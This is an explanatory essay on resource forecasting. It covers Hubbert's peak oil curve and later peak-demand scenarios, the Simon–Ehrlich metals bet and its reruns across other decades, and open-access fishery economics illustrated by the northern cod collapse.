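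High prices made shale drilling worthwhile on a large scale. Oil rose from about $65 a barrel in 2005 to $145 in the summer of 2008, and after a crash it was expensive again from 2011 to 2014. When the price then collapsed, companies drilled less and American output dipped. The energy writer Kurt Cobb, in Resilience's *M. King Hubbert and the future of peak oil* (2016), took this as a sign that shale depended on high prices, and doubted that the country would ever beat its 1970 record. It beat the record in 2018, when oil was much cheaper than in 2011–14. High prices had paid for the early wells, and by 2018 companies could produce more oil for less money.

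Investors also paid for some of the boom. Blair Fix, who defends Hubbert on his blog Economics from the Top Down, notes that shale companies accepted large losses while they expanded and that the profits they had promised mostly failed to appear. Shale oil may therefore have sold for less than its full cost in those years. Output might not have grown so fast without investors willing to accept losses, although the oil and the new technique were both real.

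### What Ohio and Illinois could have taught

Hubbert warned of this kind of reversal in his paper. He wrote that output must return to zero "after passing through one or several maxima", and he gave two states as examples.

Ohio's oil production rose sharply from 1884, peaked in about 1896 and then slowly declined. Production in Illinois peaked twice. Glacial debris covers almost the entire state, so the first oil prospectors had only a few rock outcrops to guide them. Starting in about 1905, they found most of the oil they could find this way in roughly five years, and output then declined for 25 years. In 1937 companies began exploring with seismographs, which use vibrations to map buried rock. Production reached its second peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first.

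Anyone who had fitted a single curve to Illinois's oil production in 1930 would have concluded that the state had nearly run out of oil. The production figures did not show that a second peak was coming, because it depended on a tool nobody was yet using there. Geologists had a better basis for forecasting because they knew the whole Illinois basin might contain oil. Hubbert himself used such knowledge to predict a third production cycle in Illinois, with oil from deeper rocks and from flooding old fields with water.

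For the country as a whole, however, he drew one peak. He thought oil recovery would improve too slowly over the next 10 or 15 years to change the date of the peak, and that the improvements would probably just make the decline gentler. This was reasonable for that period, but his curve continued for another century. Even Ohio, his example of a single rise and fall, produced more than 27 million barrels in 2019, exceeding its record from the 1890s.

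### The moving date of the world peak

Hubbert also forecast that world oil output would peak in about 2000. He estimated total recoverable oil at 1,250 billion barrels and assumed that output would reach about two and a half times its 1956 level. In the early 1970s, he calculated that the peak might come as soon as the mid-1990s. The oil shocks of that decade led to the first sustained fall in world consumption, which left more oil in the ground, and he moved his forecast to a later date. His new estimate was close to one by the US Energy Information Administration, which gave 2010 as the probable year and 1995 to 2035 as the range.

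In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that oil and gas were "simply running out", and that world oil production could probably keep rising for another six or eight years. Vincent McKelvey, the Geological Survey director who had argued that ingenuity would enlarge resources, had to resign soon afterwards, which delighted Hubbert.

Interest in peak oil faded when oil became cheap in the 1980s and revived in 1998, when the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère published *The End of Cheap Oil* in Scientific American. They used a bell-shaped curve to predict that world production would peak soon after 2000 and then decline irreversibly. Kenneth Deffeyes, another geologist, predicted the exact day of the peak.

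| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected world peak |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbert | 1956 | about 2000 |
| Hubbert | early 1970s | as early as the mid-1990s |
| Carter | 1977 | 1983 to 1985 |
| Energy Information Administration | late 1970s | about 2010 |
| Campbell and Laherrère | 1998 | soon after 2000 |
| Deffeyes | by 2005 | 24 November 2005 |

Some of their allies expected a catastrophe. L. F. Ivanhoe wrote of "economic implosion", and the engineer Richard Duncan thought people would end up living like the hunter-gatherers of Olduvai Gorge in Africa. Instead, world output in 2018 was nearly 14% higher than in 2005. Hubbert's estimate of the world's recoverable oil, like his estimate for the United States, has proved too low, as the world has pumped more than 1,250 billion barrels since 1970 alone.

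### The Simmons–Tierney bet

Matthew Simmons, who ran an investment bank in Houston, was one of the few forecasters to bet money on his prediction. His book *Twilight in the Desert* argued that Saudi oil production would soon decline. In August 2005, with oil at about $65 a barrel, he bet the journalist John Tierney $5,000 that the average price in 2010 would be at least $200 in 2005 dollars. Tierney admits in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Economic Optimism?* (2010) that he knew little about Saudi oil. He was copying the economist Julian Simon, who had made a similar bet on metals, and Simon's widow Rita put up half the stake.

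For a while Simmons seemed to be winning. Even after oil fell from $145 to below $50 in late 2008, he told a reporter he had no regrets, because 2010 was "an eternity from now". Oil averaged just under $80 in 2010, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, and his colleagues conceded the bet.

Simmons lost badly, but the bet was a weak test of peak oil. The real price had risen by about 9%, so he was right about the direction. To win, he needed it to rise by 25% a year for five years, far more than a peak in output would imply. Even the 2008 spike fell short of his threshold. His friend Steve Andrews called it "a bet too far" and maintained that the era of cheap oil had ended. The recession helped Tierney by cutting demand, although a price forecast has to allow for recessions. The result did refute the belief, held by many people in 2005, that oil was about to become so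 scarce that its price would triple.

### Was the theory refuted?

Deming, Smil and the energy economist Michael Lynch all say that it was. Deming thinks the method was unsound from the beginning. If output can have several peaks, a forecaster who sees one cannot know whether another will follow, and the success of 1970 proved nothing. Lynch adds that Hubbert never had a reason for choosing a bell curve. A good fit also does not show that a resource is running out. The geologist Peter McCabe pointed out in 1998 that Pennsylvania's production of anthracite, a hard coal, had closely followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve, yet plenty of coal remained because output had fallen with demand.

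Deming also blames Hubbert's politics. In the 1930s Hubbert joined the technocracy movement, which wanted engineers rather than markets to run the economy, and Deming argues that this led him to overlook what prices and invention can do. Hubbert's politics may explain why he paid so little attention to prices, but they have no bearing on whether his curve was right, and he still correctly predicted the date of the American peak.

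Hubbert's defenders begin with the 38 years of decline. In 1956 he warned of a growing gap between how much oil Americans wanted and how much they could produce. In the early 1970s, shortly before the embargo, US imports nearly doubled from 3.2 to 6.2 million barrels a day. Richard Gonzalez, a critic in the oil industry, had correctly said in 1957 that totals of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low. But a government planning its energy supply for the rest of the century would have done better to listen to Hubbert. Deming's claim that the model had no predictive value is too strong, although nobody in 1970 could have known how long its success would last.

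Defenders also argue that conventional crude, meaning oil that flows to an ordinary well, has peaked as predicted. Fix dates this peak to 2005, and Cobb, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA), dates it to 2006. According to a talk by the analyst Steven Kopits, reported by the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, the industry spent $1.5 trillion on exploring for and developing oil and gas between 1998 and 2005, and crude output rose by 8.6 million barrels a day. After 2005 it spent about $2.5 trillion on conventional crude alone, but output of that crude fell by 1 million barrels a day. All the growth in supply in this later period came from unconventional sources, such as shale oil and the liquids that companies separate from natural gas.

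These figures are strong evidence that the easier oil had become harder to replace. The commodity boom, which also made rigs and steel expensive, probably explains part of the extra spending, but it can hardly explain all of it. So the theory works better as a forecast of rising costs than of falling supply.

It is less clear that shale should be left out when judging Hubbert. He limited his estimate to oil that companies could produce with the methods of 1956, and he listed oil shale, which he put at about 1,000 billion barrels, and tar sands separately as possible replacements. Oil shale contains solid organic matter that has to be heated to make oil, whereas the recent boom came from tight oil, which is already liquid and is trapped in rock. Fix confuses the two in concluding that Hubbert already knew about the oil that fracturing later released. Refiners use tight oil as they use other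 crude, so if the oil from every new technique is excluded, conventional oil can peak on schedule without buyers noticing.

Fix made two predictions that readers can check. The first is a second US peak in about 2020, followed by a steep decline. It assumes that Americans will eventually extract 200 billion barrels from shale, a fifth of the oil-shale figure. American output fell during the pandemic but passed its 2019 level in 2023, so any second peak is later than predicted. The other prediction comes from a model by John Hallock and colleagues, in which world output of conventional oil falls to its 1960 level by 2040. Fix finds that the model has matched actual output to within 2%. This match is less impressive because Hallock's team published a range of scenarios in 2004 and picked out the best-fitting one ten years later. The predicted decline is also still to come, as it is in World3,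 the model behind The Limits to Growth, so the good fit does not test that part of the forecast.

### From peak supply to peak demand

Most forecasters who now predict a peak in oil production expect falling demand to cause it. Output would rise and fall much as Hubbert drew it, but the price would fall, whereas a supply shortage would raise it, and a lot of oil would stay in the ground. British coal went through something like this in the twentieth century.

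In 2023 the IEA predicted for the first time that oil demand would peak within the decade. The Edge Singapore reported that the agency expected demand to reach 102 million barrels a day by the late 2020s, followed by "an undulating plateau lasting for many years". The forecast came from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which includes firm policy plans that governments have not yet brought into force. Electric cars are the main reason demand levels off. In the 2025 version of the scenario, 90% of the cars sold in China are electric by 2035, and Chinese oil demand is 1 million barrels a day lower than in 2024. Indian demand grows by 2 million barrels a day over the same period.

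The 2025 outlook also brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which has no peak and counts only policies already in force, as Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) describes. The agency had last used it in 2019. A few months before the 2025 outlook, Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the agency's modelling of a peak "total nonsense" and threatened to withdraw American support, which makes up 14% of its budget. According to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025), the agency denied that it had added the scenario under American pressure. Showing scenarios with and without a peak makes it easier to see how much the peak depends on policy.

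The 2026 outlook, published in November, kept both. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, writes that the main scenarios changed little despite that year's disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The agency also added an Additional Response Case, in which governments react to the disruption by speeding up electrification and saving energy. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* gives the figures for this case.

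| IEA outlook and scenario | Oil demand in 2035 (million barrels a day) | Oil demand in 2050 (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Stated Policies | 100 | 97 |
| 2025, Current Policies | 105 | 113 |
| 2026, Stated Policies | just over 101 | – |
| 2026, Additional Response | 97 | 85 |

The IEA's 2026 outlook therefore depends on what governments do. Demand is close to its peak if they carry out the policies they have prepared, and it falls considerably if they go further. If they stop at the laws already in force, demand may keep growing until at least 2050. OPEC forecasts more growth than the IEA does in any of these scenarios. In 2025 it forecast demand of 123 million barrels a day in 2050, and Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026) reports that it has since raised its long-term forecast. Each organisation has reasons to prefer its own forecast, since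 OPEC's members sell oil and most of the IEA's members import it.

Forecasts of peak demand can fail much as Hubbert's did, if drivers adopt electric cars more slowly than expected or some new use for oil appears. A temporary fall in demand is also easy to mistake for the start of a lasting decline. In August 2026, according to Gulf News' *IEA expects 2026 oil demand to drop by 1.6 mb/d*, the IEA expected demand to drop by 1.6 million barrels a day that year and then grow by 2.4 million in 2027.

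The IEA's price projections show how far the debate has moved from geology. In the 2025 outlook, oil costs $25 a barrel in 2050 if the world cuts its net carbon emissions to zero by then. Under current policies it costs $106, enough to pay for the new fields needed to supply 113 million barrels a day.

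## The Simon–Ehrlich wager and how it would have ended in other decades

John Tierney modelled his oil bet on one that Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, had won against Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University. In 1980 they bet on whether five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. Ehrlich thought a growing population would make them scarcer, while Simon thought people would find more than they used. All five became cheaper relative to other goods, and opponents of environmental regulation have cited the result ever since. But other researchers have rerun the bet over other decades, and Ehrlich would have won in many of them.

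### Fears of overpopulation

Twenty years before the bet, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population since the time of Christ and fitted a formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

Here N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the date at which N becomes infinite. The best fit put that date in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explaining that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

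Each doubling in this formula takes about half the time that remains, whereas under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. Malthus had expected hunger and disease to slow population growth, but Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that larger populations grow faster, because people who can communicate work together against nature. They therefore did not expect famine, and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" instead.

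The formula matched the historical estimates to within about 7% and worked fairly well until around 1993. For 2019 it gives 23 billion people, about three times the actual number. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), published in Popular Science a month before that date, puts the population at about 8.3 billion. People had begun having fewer children, as the 1960 paper had urged, but this change had hardly started when the paper was written, so its two thousand years of data could not show it.

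Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) returned to the older fear of famine. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, and it sold 3 million copies, according to *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026), a hostile essay published some months after Ehrlich's death. Famine on that scale did not occur. In 1969 Ehrlich also said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000.

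### Simon's argument

Simon accepted that population growth could make a material scarce for a while. He argued that the higher price would lead people to use less, search for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. Most economists would agree with this. But he also claimed, in a passage quoted in Resilience's *Lucky economists, unlucky scientists?*, that the price would eventually fall below its level before the shortage.

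This can happen because a new technique usually stays in use after the shortage that prompted it has ended. But better techniques are not guaranteed to outweigh poorer deposits, so the claim depends on the historical record. According to The Skeptical Liberal's *The Simon-Ehrlich Wager* (2005), Simon reminded his supporters after winning that he had only been more likely to win than to lose, with better chances over longer periods.

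### The terms and the payment

Simon offered in Social Science Quarterly to bet $10,000 that raw materials not under government control would not cost more in the long run. His opponent could choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted with two other scientists, John Holdren and John Harte, and they chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The final contract was for $1,000.

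The two sides took $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices and agreed to value the same quantities in September 1990, adjusting for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if the basket cost less. Simon took the larger risk, because a price can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. A further clause cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the settlement date.

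Hannah Ritchie compares yearly average metal prices in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). In real terms, tin and tungsten became more than 60% cheaper and copper about 20% cheaper, while chromium and nickel prices fell only slightly. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The $576 cheque makes the fall in metal prices look larger than it was. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, in an article that HumanProgress reprinted, put the real fall at 36%, not 57.6%. The two figures are consistent if the payment was in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by about 58%, so the $1,000 basket had to cost about $1,580 in 1990 to keep up with inflation. A payment of $576 implies that it cost about $1,004, almost the same as in 1980. Copper's real price fell by 20% during 58% inflation, which means its dollar price rose by about a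 quarter, so Kirchner cannot be right that all five metals had fallen even before adjusting for inflation.

### Why the metals became cheaper

The bet began after a decade of high inflation and just before a sharp recession in 1981 and 1982, which reduced demand for metals. The recession cannot fully explain the fall in prices, since the world economy had recovered long before the bet ended in 1990. Most of the bet also took place in the second half of Jacks's 1965–1996 price cycle, when new mines were adding to supply.

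From 1956, governments of producing and consuming countries tried to stabilise the price of tin through a series of agreements. In the late 1970s the price rose steeply, and manufacturers began replacing tin with aluminium and plastic in packaging. Miners opened rich new deposits in the Brazilian Amazon, and by the end of the 1980s Brazil was producing about a quarter of the world's tin. To support the price, the International Tin Council kept a quarter of a year's output off the market. It ran out of money in October 1985, and by March 1986 the price had dropped from $5.50 a pound to $2.50.

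Mohide, in *The tin metal scheme that went wrong*, reports that Malaysia shut 213 of its 438 tin mines in 1985 and laid off 8,700 workers. The closures did not end the glut. In October 1990, just after the bet ended, The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut* quoted a US government mining expert who said demand had fallen for ten years while production had risen.

Tin illustrates Simon's argument well in one way, because high prices brought in new mines and substitutes until the cartel could not afford to hold the price up. But the 1980 price was partly political, so the fall exaggerates how much more plentiful tin had become. Tin was also an odd choice, because Simon's original challenge excluded materials under government control. Without tin, Simon would have won less money but still won, because the other four metals had also become cheaper.

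### Rerunning the bet

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every possible starting year from 1900. Each bet put equal amounts of money into the five metals and compared the basket's real value at the start with its real value ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The actual decade, 1980 to 1990, was among his 15 worst.

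Other researchers have reached different results, mostly from the same US Geological Survey prices. Dave McClintick and Ross Emmett looked only at the ten separate decades of the twentieth century. Pooley and Tupy measured prices in hours of work, and Our World in Data scored each metal separately. Kirchner followed single long bets to 2024, using Jacks's price series.

| Test | Design | Result |
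|---|---|---|
| McClintick and Emmett (2005) | Ten separate decades, 1900–2000 | Simon wins five by large margins, and also a bet on the whole century |
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 twenty-five-year periods, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Pooley and Tupy | 110 ten-year periods, 1900–2019, in hours of work | Simon wins 54.2% |
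| Pooley and Tupy | The same, without periods ending in wartime | Simon wins 69.9% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, by decade since 1900 | About even |
| Kirchner | One bet from 1980 to 2024, without tungsten | Copper and chromium cost more, nickel and tin less |
| Kirchner | One bet from 1900 to 2024, without tungsten | Simon is ahead for 99 years, but by 2024 only copper and nickel cost less |

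The outcome depends heavily on the starting year. In a count by the investor Paul Kedrosky, reported in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon won eight of the ten bets that started in the 1980s but only four of those that started in the 1990s, which ended during China's industrial boom. In a 2009 draft by Kiel and colleagues, which used data up to 2007, Ehrlich's average gain was 10.5%. Adding one more year of data raised the average to 12.8%, which implies that he gained roughly 240% on the bet from 1998 to 2008.

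Ninety-nine bets are also much weaker evidence than they appear, because they overlap. A bet starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one starting in 1951. Only ten complete, separate decades fit between 1900 and 2008, and six wins out of ten would be unremarkable even if each decade were a coin toss.

Putting equal sums into each metal gives Ehrlich a further advantage. If one metal doubles in price over a decade while another halves, and both return to their old prices in the next decade, neither has become scarcer overall. But $200 of each becomes $400 and $100 in the first decade, so Ehrlich wins by $100. If the bet restarts with $200 of each, he wins the second decade by the same amount. This probably explains part of the gap between his 61.6% and the even split that Ritchie found when she scored the metals one at a time.

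Simon does better when prices are measured in hours of work. Pooley and Tupy divided the price of the basket by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers and found that it fell by 87% between 1900 and 2019. In dollars, both the basket and consumer prices rose about thirtyfold, so the metals' price relative to other goods hardly changed, and nearly all of the 87% fall came from pay rising faster than prices. Pay outpaced consumer prices by about 1.7% a year, so Ehrlich typically needed a real price rise of about 19% to win a ten-year bet measured in hours of work. This measure is good for judging whether workers can afford more metal, but not whether metal has become scarcer relative to other goods.

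Leaving out wartime is harder to justify. The original clause covered war on the day the bet ended, but Pooley and Tupy use it to exclude 37 of their 110 years. They count the War on Terror as wartime, which removes some of Ehrlich's best results, those from the commodity boom of the 2000s.

Emmett returned to the question with Jesse Grabowski in *Better lucky than good* (2022), which treats the bet as an investment in which Simon profited if prices fell. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) reports that Ehrlich won 63% of Emmett and Grabowski's simulated repeats. Such simulations project past price behaviour forward, so they are not independent evidence that metals are becoming scarcer. The general finding that Simon was lucky in his decade is still convincing. The same data give little support to his claim that longer bets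 would favour him, since Ehrlich's share of wins falls only from 61.6% to 59.5% when the bets last 25 years.

### The latest decade

Ehrlich would have won a bet from 2015 to 2025 but lost one from 2014 to 2024. The table gives approximate values for $200 worth of copper, nickel and tin at the end of each bet, using annual average prices. The nickel and tin prices come from *Global price of Nickel* and *Global price of Tin*, two FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the closing copper prices come from Flanagan.

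| | 2014 to 2024 | 2015 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | $266 | $352 |
| Nickel | $199 | $256 |
| Tin | $275 | $424 |
| Three metals together | $740 | $1,032 |
| Value at which all five match inflation | $1,325 | $1,360 |
| Left for tungsten and chromium to supply | $585 | $328 |

Both bets can be settled without exact prices for tungsten and chromium, which together start at $400. In the 2015 to 2025 bet, their combined value would have had to fall 18% for Simon to break even, but both metals' dollar prices rose. In the 2014 to 2024 bet, their combined value would have had to rise 46% for Ehrlich to break even, but tungsten became cheaper and chromium did not rise nearly enough to make up for it.

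The winner changes because copper, nickel and tin were all 20% to 30% cheaper in 2015 than a year earlier. Starting the bet in that slump favors Ehrlich, just as starting after a decade of rising prices favored Simon in the real wager.

Politics also raised some prices in 2025. *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026) reports that the Rotterdam price of tungsten concentrate doubled during the year, after the United States raised tariffs on Chinese tungsten products and China restricted exports. But Ehrlich would have won on copper, nickel and tin alone, with their prices combined. Tin more than doubled in price, although *Tin* (Friedline, 2026) describes the world's tin resources as extensive enough to sustain recent output well into the future. Nickel was the exception, at about 6% cheaper in real terms than in 2015. Its supply had exceeded use every year since 2022, according to *Nickel* (USGS, 2026).

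### The rematch that never happened

Simon offered Ehrlich a second, larger bet on the same terms, and Ehrlich declined. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed betting on other trends, many of them environmental, such as rising temperatures. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *An Appraisal of Paul Ehrlich's Counterbet Offer to Julian Simon, Part 1*, found that most of the trends they could measure satisfactorily favored Ehrlich and Schneider over the first ten years. Simon would have done well on the measures he preferred. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004, and food supply per person also increased. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* reports that Simon would have lost on only one of his indicators, skin cancer. Each man could therefore have won on his own choice of measures, which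 suggests that they disagreed about what to measure as well as about what would happen.

### What ten years of prices can show

The original bet fairly tested Ehrlich's belief that metals were about to become much more expensive, which proved wrong. But the bet was a poor test of whether metals were becoming scarcer in the long run. Suppose Simon's theory gave metals a 60% chance of becoming cheaper over ten years, and Ehrlich's gave them 40%. Someone undecided between the two in 1980 should then have been only 60% confident in Simon's theory after he won.

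A price rise alone also doesn't show whether demand is growing or supply is shrinking. Marginal Revolution argues that metals became more expensive in the 2000s because China and India were getting richer, the opposite of the disaster Ehrlich had predicted. This is a good answer to Ehrlich's wider forecast, but it does not defend Simon's claim about prices, which made no exception for rising demand. *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* (Lawn, 2010) adds that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another. If all five metals and most other goods became harder to produce at the same time, their relative prices might hardly change.

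The long record is more useful than the bet. Our World in Data finds that the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel as in 1900, while the real prices of the five metals have changed little, with the possible exception of chromium. This is strong evidence against Ehrlich's expectation that prices would rise steeply. It gives less support to Simon's bolder claim that prices would fall, since they ended up roughly where they started.

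A better bet would last at least 30 years, long enough to cover a typical price cycle, and would compare average prices over several years at each end instead of prices in two Septembers. It would include dozens of materials, selected by a rule such as the value of their output, so that neither side's choice of metals could decide the result. It would average the price changes so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. The parties would also need to agree beforehand how to treat wars, cartels and export bans, and whether to measure prices against other goods or against wages.

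They should record output as well as price. If price and output both rise, demand is probably growing faster than supply. If price rises for many years while output falls, depletion is a more likely explanation, unless a government or cartel is holding supply back. Each side should also say how large a change it expects. Simon and Ehrlich bet only on the direction of prices, so a real rise of 1% would have made Ehrlich the winner without supporting his forecast.

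## Fisheries and other resources that did run out

In a fishery that anyone may enter, a high price attracts more boats and can leave everyone with less fish, whereas Simon expected a high price to end a shortage. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced most overfishing to the lack of rent on fish in the sea. Nobody owns the fish until someone catches them, so nobody can charge a crew for taking them.

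### How a higher price can reduce the catch

Economists usually combine Gordon's argument with the logistic equation, which Hubbert used for oil. Let S be the stock of fish, K the largest stock the sea can support, and r the growth rate of a very small stock. Each year the stock grows by

rS(1 − S/K)

Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and when the sea is nearly full. It is fastest at half of K. If E boats go out and each catches a fraction q of the stock, known as the catchability, the total catch is qES. With a price of p per tonne and a yearly cost of c per boat, the fleet's profit is

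pqES − cE

Under open access, boats join while there is a profit to be made and leave when there is a loss, so the fleet settles where profit is zero. The stock that remains is then

S = c/(pq)

Doubling the price of fish halves the surviving stock. Better nets or sonar that double catchability (q) have the same effect, as does a subsidy that halves the cost of fishing effort (c).

In a made-up example, the sea can hold a million tonnes of fish, r is 0.4, each boat catches 0.05% of the stock a year, and a boat costs $150,000 a year to run. In the last two columns, a single owner controls the fishery and runs the number of boats that earns the most each year.

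| Price per tonne | Boats, open access | Stock, open access (tonnes) | Catch, open access (tonnes) | Stock, single owner (tonnes) | Catch, single owner (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 320 | 600,000 | 96,000 | 800,000 | 64,000 |
| $1,000 | 560 | 300,000 | 84,000 | 650,000 | 91,000 |
| $2,000 | 680 | 150,000 | 51,000 | 575,000 | 98,000 |

When the price rises from $500 to $2,000 under open access, twice as many boats catch about half as much fish. Economists call this a backward-bending supply curve, a term that *The Backward-Bending Supply Curve of the Fishing Industry* applied to Gordon's theory. The owner catches more after the same price rise, but never takes the stock below half of K, where it grows fastest. However, the mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that if a species breeds slowly and is cheap to catch, an owner may earn more by killing all of it and banking the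 money.

In the model, some fish always survive because the last ones cost too much to find. This assumes that q stays the same as the stock shrinks. Cod gather in dense groups to spawn, so a trawler can fill its nets from a small stock almost as quickly as from a large one. Fishing then stays profitable for longer, and catches stay good until the stock is nearly gone.

### Northern cod

Crews fishing off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland took about 250,000 tonnes of cod a year in the century before 1950, with no obvious sign of decline, according to *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990). An 1883 report for the British government, quoted in *Unnatural Disaster* (Brubaker, 2000), called cod and "probably all of the great sea fisheries" inexhaustible, which was nearly true given the boats of the time.

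From the 1950s, European trawlers could fish in winter in the deep water where the cod gathered to spawn, and they later added sonar and on-board freezing. The catch reached 810,000 tonnes in 1968, of which Canadian boats took only about 120,000 tonnes (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*). By 1978 the total catch had fallen to 138,000 tonnes.

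In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast, where at least 95% of the stock usually lived. This ended open access in the strict sense, because the government now set the quotas that mattered. But a crew that left a cod in the water still had no claim to it the following year. Brubaker also blames subsidies for drawing too many people into the industry. In Gordon's model, a subsidy has the same effect as lowering c, the cost of fishing effort.

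Emery (1992), in *The Northern Cod Crisis*, a briefing for Canada's parliament, gives the catches and quotas, here in thousands of tonnes:

| Year | Inshore catch | Offshore catch | Total catch | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 81 | 57 | 138 | 135 |
| 1982 | 113 | 117 | 230 | 230 |
| 1986 | 72 | 179 | 251 | 266 |
| 1988 | 101 | 168 | 269 | 266 |
| 1990 | 113 | 106 | 219 | 199 |
| 1991 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 190 |

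Managers meant to take less than a fifth of the exploitable fish each year, but they greatly overestimated the stock. Government scientists judged its size partly from trawlers' catch rates, which more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Baird and colleagues, who worked on the official estimates, later explained that some of this increase came from more efficient fleets. Research surveys always gave lower estimates. The assessors usually chose a figure midway between the two, with no good reason to weight them equally.

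The 1986 survey found far more cod than earlier ones. The scientists attributed the low counts of 1984 and 1985 partly to cold water and let the new count influence their estimate of 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four and over. By 1990 they thought the true figure for 1986 had been about 60% of that. Harris's review panel concluded that fishing had been at least twice as heavy as intended since 1977.

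Official optimism had also encouraged people to invest in boats and fish plants. In 1982 a government task force projected that Canada's quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987. *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) lists such long-term forecasts among the ways assessment errors can lead to overfishing, because the forecasts encourage the industry to build too much capacity.

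### The warnings and the moratorium

Inshore fishers, who relied on cod coming to the coast each summer, suspected something was wrong before the government did. Between 1982 and 1986 their catch fell by more than a third, while the offshore catch rose by half. The inshore fishers blamed the trawlers and paid researchers at Memorial University in Newfoundland to review the official estimates. In 1986 the researchers concluded that crews were catching cod much too fast for the stock to grow.

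Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich describe in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* how the fisheries department dismissed this review as superficial and biased. That November, one of the department's own scientists, George Winters, also argued that the department had overestimated the stock since 1977. The department's advisory committee agreed that past estimates had been too high, but then repeated the June estimate that the stock was growing.

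By early 1989 the scientists had corrected the estimate, and their usual rule implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set a quota of 235,000 to limit job losses. The next year Harris's panel urged an immediate cut in fishing, which was taking more than a third of the exploitable cod each year. The government refused to reduce the 1990 quota further because of the hardship that would cause. Even the panel was too optimistic, since it saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

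By 1992 scientists put the cod spawning stock at 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes, down from 1.6 million tonnes thirty years earlier and about 400,000 tonnes four years earlier. On 2 July the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year moratorium. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) puts the job losses at around 30,000.

The moratorium lasted 32 years instead of the planned two. The two-year plan was based on another bad forecast, the department's projection that the spawning stock could grow more than sixfold by 1994. Hutchings and colleagues point out that this required growth of at least 126% a year, when published estimates for northern cod ranged from 9% to 19%. At those rates, a sixfold increase would take 10 to 21 years.

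### What caused the collapse

Overfishing made the stock vulnerable, but scientists still disagree about how much of the final crash it explains. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman tested whether too few young cod had joined six Canadian stocks before those stocks collapsed. They found no such shortage, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%.

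Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural deaths among older cod rose sharply in the early 1990s. At the peak rate, natural causes would have killed about 92% of them in a year, up from less than a third before. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. Some of the deaths counted as natural may have been unreported catches, although the department tried to allow for this in its model.

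If crews had caught only 125,000 tonnes a year from 1989 to 1991, they would have left about 250,000 tonnes more fish in the sea, more than twice the 1992 spawning stock. Nobody can say how many of those fish would have survived the next few years.

Brubaker argues that fishers with permanent, exclusive rights to the cod would have conserved it. They would have had more reason to take the warnings seriously, but until 1988 they would have relied on the same mistaken estimates. The case for ownership is stronger for 1989 to 1991, when the government knew the stock was smaller than estimated and still set quotas that allowed heavy fishing.

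### The cod today

The Canadian government ended the moratorium in 2024. In 2026 it announced that the northern cod quota would rise from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes and gives it a 70% chance of being in the "Healthy Zone".

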